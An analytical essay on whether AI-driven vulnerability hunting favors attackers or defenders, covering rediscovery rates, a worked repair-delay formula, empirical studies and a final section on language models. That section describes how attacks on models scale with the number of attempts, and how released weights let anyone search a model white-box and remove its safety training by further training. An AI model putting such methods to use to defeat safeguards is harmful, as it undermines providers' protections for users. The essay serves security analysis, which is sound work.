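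When a search finds few flaws in a well-tested program, the tool may have reached its limit while more flaws remain. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found signs that the OpenBSD operating system was running out of flaws. A later analysis with more data found that the depletion started later and went more slowly than Ozment had estimated, and in 2026 Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. That spring, the same model found only one real flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code, according to CyberScoop, but curl had 22 to fix by October.

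### How often two parties find the same flaw

If attackers and defenders usually find different flaws, defenders can fix everything they find and still leave attackers many to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a 2005 argument by Eric Rescorla that the two sides find the same flaws so rarely that defenders' searches barely reduce the number available to attackers. The best study Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported the claim that such overlap is rare, though not conclusively.

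Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found in *Taking Stock* that 12.7% of the flaws in their data were rediscovered, whereas earlier researchers had put the rate between 1% and 9%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products came in the first month after the flaw was disclosed.

Those figures predate AI agents, which seem to have raised the rate. By April 2026, independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws to Red Hat before the fixes were public. Lang (2026), who works on encryption there, cited these duplicates to support Jacob Bachmeyer's argument that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already publicly known. Linus Torvalds similarly told people reporting Linux bugs that if they found a bug with AI, somebody else probably had too (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning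 software maintainers in junk security reports*).

These are reports from busy maintainers, who notice duplicates but can't measure the overlap rate. *HoF-Bench* (2026) ran a more controlled test, giving ten cheap models the files containing flaws that AI systems had previously found and checking whether they could find the same flaws again. No single run found most of the flaws, but repeated runs together did, and spreading the runs across different models found even more. Because the models were given the right files, the test shows only that rediscovering a flaw costs little for someone who knows where to look.

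*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on code changes that introduced a vulnerability. The best agents each found about three in four. If their errors were independent, three such agents together would miss less than 2%, but the three leading agents together missed about 10%. An attacker's agent is therefore more likely to miss a flaw if a defender's agent of the same generation also missed it.

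*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that automation could instead favor attackers, because AI output is partly random and the two sides might find different flaws in the same program. That is probably true of single runs, but the difference should shrink when both sides run their agents many times, as *HoF-Bench* suggests.

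In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, greater overlap between the flaws that the attacker and defender find helps the defender, because it leaves the attacker with fewer flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Overlap helps less when repairs are slow. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) points out that the second finder may be a criminal who uses the flaw while the developers are still keeping it secret.

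### An illustration of repair delay

A simple calculation with invented search rates illustrates how faster searching can make repair delays more harmful. It does not estimate real risk.

Suppose that an attacker finds a given flaw at a constant rate of *a* per year and a defender finds it at a rate of *d*. The repair takes L years. The attacker is too late only if the defender finds the flaw first, which has probability *d*/(*a* + *d*), and the attacker then fails to find it during the repair, which has probability *e*^(−*a*L). The chance that the attacker gets there before the fix is therefore

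1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] × *e*^(−*a*L)

| Case | *a* | *d* | Repair delay | Attacker gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 months | 22% |
| Both search ten times faster | 1 | 4 | 3 months | 38% |
| Both search and repair ten times faster | 1 | 4 | 9 days | 22% |
| Only the defender searches faster | 0.1 | 4 | 3 months | 5% |
| Only the attacker searches faster | 1 | 0.4 | 3 months | 78% |
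| Both search faster, repair is very slow | 1 | 4 | 471 days | 78% |

In the first three cases, the attacker finds the flaw before the defender one time in five, and faster repair cannot change that. At the original search speeds, a three-month repair delay adds only 2 percentage points to this 20%. When both sides search ten times faster, the same delay adds 18 points. The last row uses 471 days, the average time hospital systems take to deploy a fix, according to Guo and colleagues. At the original search speeds, a delay that long would raise the 20% to 30%.

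The fourth row supports giving defenders a new model first. In this calculation, even a temporary lead in searching helps them a lot, provided they also fix what they find.

The formula assumes that search rates stay constant, that attackers and defenders search independently, that anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it at once, and that everyone installs the fix after the same delay. If the flaws that defenders find easily are also easy for attackers to find, the formula understates the danger during a repair, because the flaws being repaired tend to be easy to find.

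It also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the defender's work, and a published patch breaks this assumption. To allow for it, split the delay into L₁, the time before the patch is public, and L₂, the time from publication to installation. If the attacker's rate rises to *h* once the patch is public, the chance becomes

1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] × *e*^(−*a*L₁ − *h*L₂)

If an attacker takes a week on average to turn a patch into an exploit, *h* is about 52 per year. If a machine gets the update a month after publication, there is about a 99% chance that the attacker has an exploit by then, almost regardless of how fast anyone searched for the original flaw. The attacker may not use it, and attackers have used only about 1% of published flaws. But for a flaw that attackers do want, the time between publication and installation can matter more than everything that happened before publication.

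### The case that attackers gain

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers protected most organizations for years. An attacker could spend months on one valuable victim or send the same generic attack to thousands, but didn't have enough skilled people to study thousands of small targets individually. AI agents could make that practical.

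An attack that costs *c*, works with probability *p* and earns *v* is profitable on average when

*p* × *v* > *c*

If the cost of an attack falls to a hundredth at the same success rate, victims worth a hundredth as much become profitable. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as an expert, victims worth a tenth as much are still profitable. An agent can therefore be much worse than an expert and still greatly increase the number of targets worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to continue tailoring attacks after the break-in, since an agent can read a victim's files and work out what is valuable.

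*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, argues that an agent needs to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to attackers. It predicts that agents will eventually excel in all four. It also warns that easy access to expertise would give ordinary criminals abilities that used to be rare, and that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch a flaw after it becomes known.

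Guo and colleagues compare the two sides task by task. They find that most of the skills that help defenders also help attackers:

| What AI can do | Use in defense | Use in attack |
|---|---|---|
| Find vulnerabilities | Fix them | Break in through them |
| Work out the cause of a crash | Decide what to repair | Develop an exploit |
| Reconstruct how finished software works | Analyze malicious programs | Study a target |
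| Write code and tests | Produce patches | Produce malicious programs |
| Configure computers automatically | Install updates | Install malicious programs |

They still expect attackers to gain more in the short term, because attackers can tolerate more errors. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again or move on to another target, but a defender has to test an automatic patch first because a faulty one can stop a hospital's computers from working. AI is better at providing the scale that attackers mainly want than the reliability that defenders need.

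Part of this comparison is out of date. Guo and colleagues found little use of AI outside research for fixing flaws at the time, and they left out attacks on cryptography because they considered these beyond AI's capabilities. AI systems now write many patches and have found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. The point about testing is less dated, since installing updates is still slow.

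There is also some evidence against a built-in attacker advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on live contests in which agents had to attack their opponents while defending their own systems and keeping them running. Attack and defense came out nearly equal when the comparison took those constraints into account. The researchers acknowledge that the contests left out staged updates, conflicts between programs and most of the other things that slow down real repairs. The results are therefore evidence that agents can defend about as well as they attack, but not that defenders of real networks can keep up.

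Recorded exploitation has risen more slowly than the number of published flaws. Finding a flaw is only part of a criminal's work, and making exploits easier to develop does little to help someone collect a ransom or avoid arrest. The case that automation favors attackers is strongest for small organizations that were never worth an expert's time.

### The case that defenders gain in the end

Defenders own the code, so they can test it before anyone else has it. A flaw that a developer finds and fixes before release needs no disclosure or update, and attackers never get to use it. An attacker usually has to wait for the finished program, and often has neither the source code nor an explanation of how the program should work.

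If developers run the best available agents on every change, attackers with similar agents should find far fewer flaws in the finished product. deSouza expects AI searches to become part of ordinary development and make code harder to exploit than ever. Schneier, Adkins and Evron describe a similar future in their essay, with developers finding and repairing flaws continuously and organizations eventually patching other companies' software without waiting for the supplier. They call this speculation, and note that patches made without the supplier's approval would raise questions about correctness and who is liable if something breaks.

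Guo and colleagues add that AI could make *formal verification* more practical, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never writing outside its own memory. The proof rules out every attack that depends on breaking that property, including attacks nobody has thought of. Formal verification has been too laborious for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took tens of person-years of expert work, and any later change to the code requires more proof work. Language models can already help write such proofs.

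*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the view that automation favors defenders. It compares the large US companies that got early access to Mythos Preview mainly with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's rules exclude. Companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed relative to the comparison group, an increase of about 36 per company per month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

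The share of the companies' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Mosk attributes most of the fall to a smaller share of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the companies disclosed them. This is consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did.

But the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change. If disclosures more than double and that number stays the same, the exploited share falls by more than half, even though attackers are doing nothing differently. This accounts for most of the fall of about two thirds in the exploited share. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers much, but it doesn't show that attackers ran short of flaws. Attackers may never have found or wanted many of the newly disclosed ones.

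Mosk acknowledges other limits. Anthropic chose the companies, Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, and the records don't show whether customers installed the fixes. These companies are also among the best equipped to repair their own products, so the results may not apply to a volunteer project or a small business.

### The case that the transition is the dangerous period

Automation could help attackers now and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model roughly predicts this, and Guo and colleagues expect it. deSouza calls the time in between a "critical window of risk". During this time, developers will be using AI to harden their software while attackers use AI against software that hasn't been hardened yet.

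The repair illustration suggests why this period could be bad even if nobody makes a mistake. The search for flaws speeds up as soon as a new model is available, but repairs speed up only when people change how they test, approve and install updates. Until repairs catch up, the chance that an attacker exploits a flaw before it is fixed can rise, even though defenders are finding many more flaws.

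How long the transition lasts depends more on the slowest repairs than on the best models. It might last months for a browser that updates itself. For a hospital device that nobody can update, it will last until someone replaces or isolates the device, which could take decades for some equipment.

There may also be more than one transition. In the code-review test, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. Even after a developer has searched code thoroughly with one generation of model, the next may therefore find new flaws in it. Defenders would need early access to each major model to keep the benefit. Later transitions should be less dangerous if fewer flaws remain and repairs have become faster, but the Arizona results give little reason to expect the number of flaws to fall quickly.

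As large companies secure their products, attackers may also turn to other targets. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the favored companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. These researchers are paid for the flaws they find, so they moved to code where flaws were easier to find. Criminals have a similar incentive. Greater risk to organizations that haven't had the same help could therefore offset some of the improvement at large companies.

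The three positions are compatible if they apply to different defenders at different times. They differ mainly on how long slow defenders will stay exposed, and whether AI will speed up testing and installation as much as it has sped up searching. Guo and colleagues knew of no work on using AI to deploy fixes, probably the area where progress would help defenders most.

### Why language models are different

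The hopeful part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model depends on *saturation*, the point at which a defender has covered every place an attacker could strike. Saturation is at least possible for a particular version of a program, because it has a finite number of flaws. A language model has no such finite set of flaws to fix, because someone can always rephrase an attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missile defense is a closer comparison. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. Attacks on language models could scale in a similar way, with

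expected successes = number of attempts × success rate per attempt

If automation lets attackers make ten times as many attempts, the defender has to cut the success rate to a tenth to keep the number of successful attacks from rising. Missile defense is an imperfect comparison, because it uses up an interceptor on each attempt, whereas a better-trained model resists every later attempt with little extra work. Training against an automated attacker has cut success rates by more than a factor of ten on some tests, but by much less on attacks that people wrote.

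Formal verification is also less promising here. Proving that a program is safe requires first stating exactly what it should and shouldn't do. Guo and colleagues point out that this is very hard for a neural network with open-ended tasks, and that existing verification methods work only on small networks.

Language models run by a single company have a large advantage over ordinary software because the provider can update a hosted model for all users at once, without anyone installing anything. The provider can also add a filter within hours while it trains a better model, and watch for anyone making thousands of attack attempts.

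| | Ordinary software | Hosted model | Model with released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a defender fix every flaw? | In principle, in one version | No known way | No known way |
| Who applies an update? | Each owner, unless updates are automatic | The provider, for everyone | Each person with a copy |
| Can the supplier withdraw the old version? | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Can attackers practice unobserved? | Usually, on their own copy | Not easily | Yes |

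When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up these advantages. Anyone can keep the old copy and use white-box methods to search it for attacks, and nobody can block their account. Zhuo and colleagues note that developers cannot effectively update a model's safeguards once its weights are public, and that a user can remove much of its safety training by training it further on a small set of examples. In the repair formula, L is infinite for anyone who keeps the old copy, and the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds is 100%.

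When a more resistant version of an open model comes out, its effect depends on who runs the model. Someone who wants help with a crime can choose the old version and has no reason to update. A company that uses the model to read its email wants protection from prompt injection and can switch to the new version, but, much like the owner of any other software, it is exposed until it installs the update.
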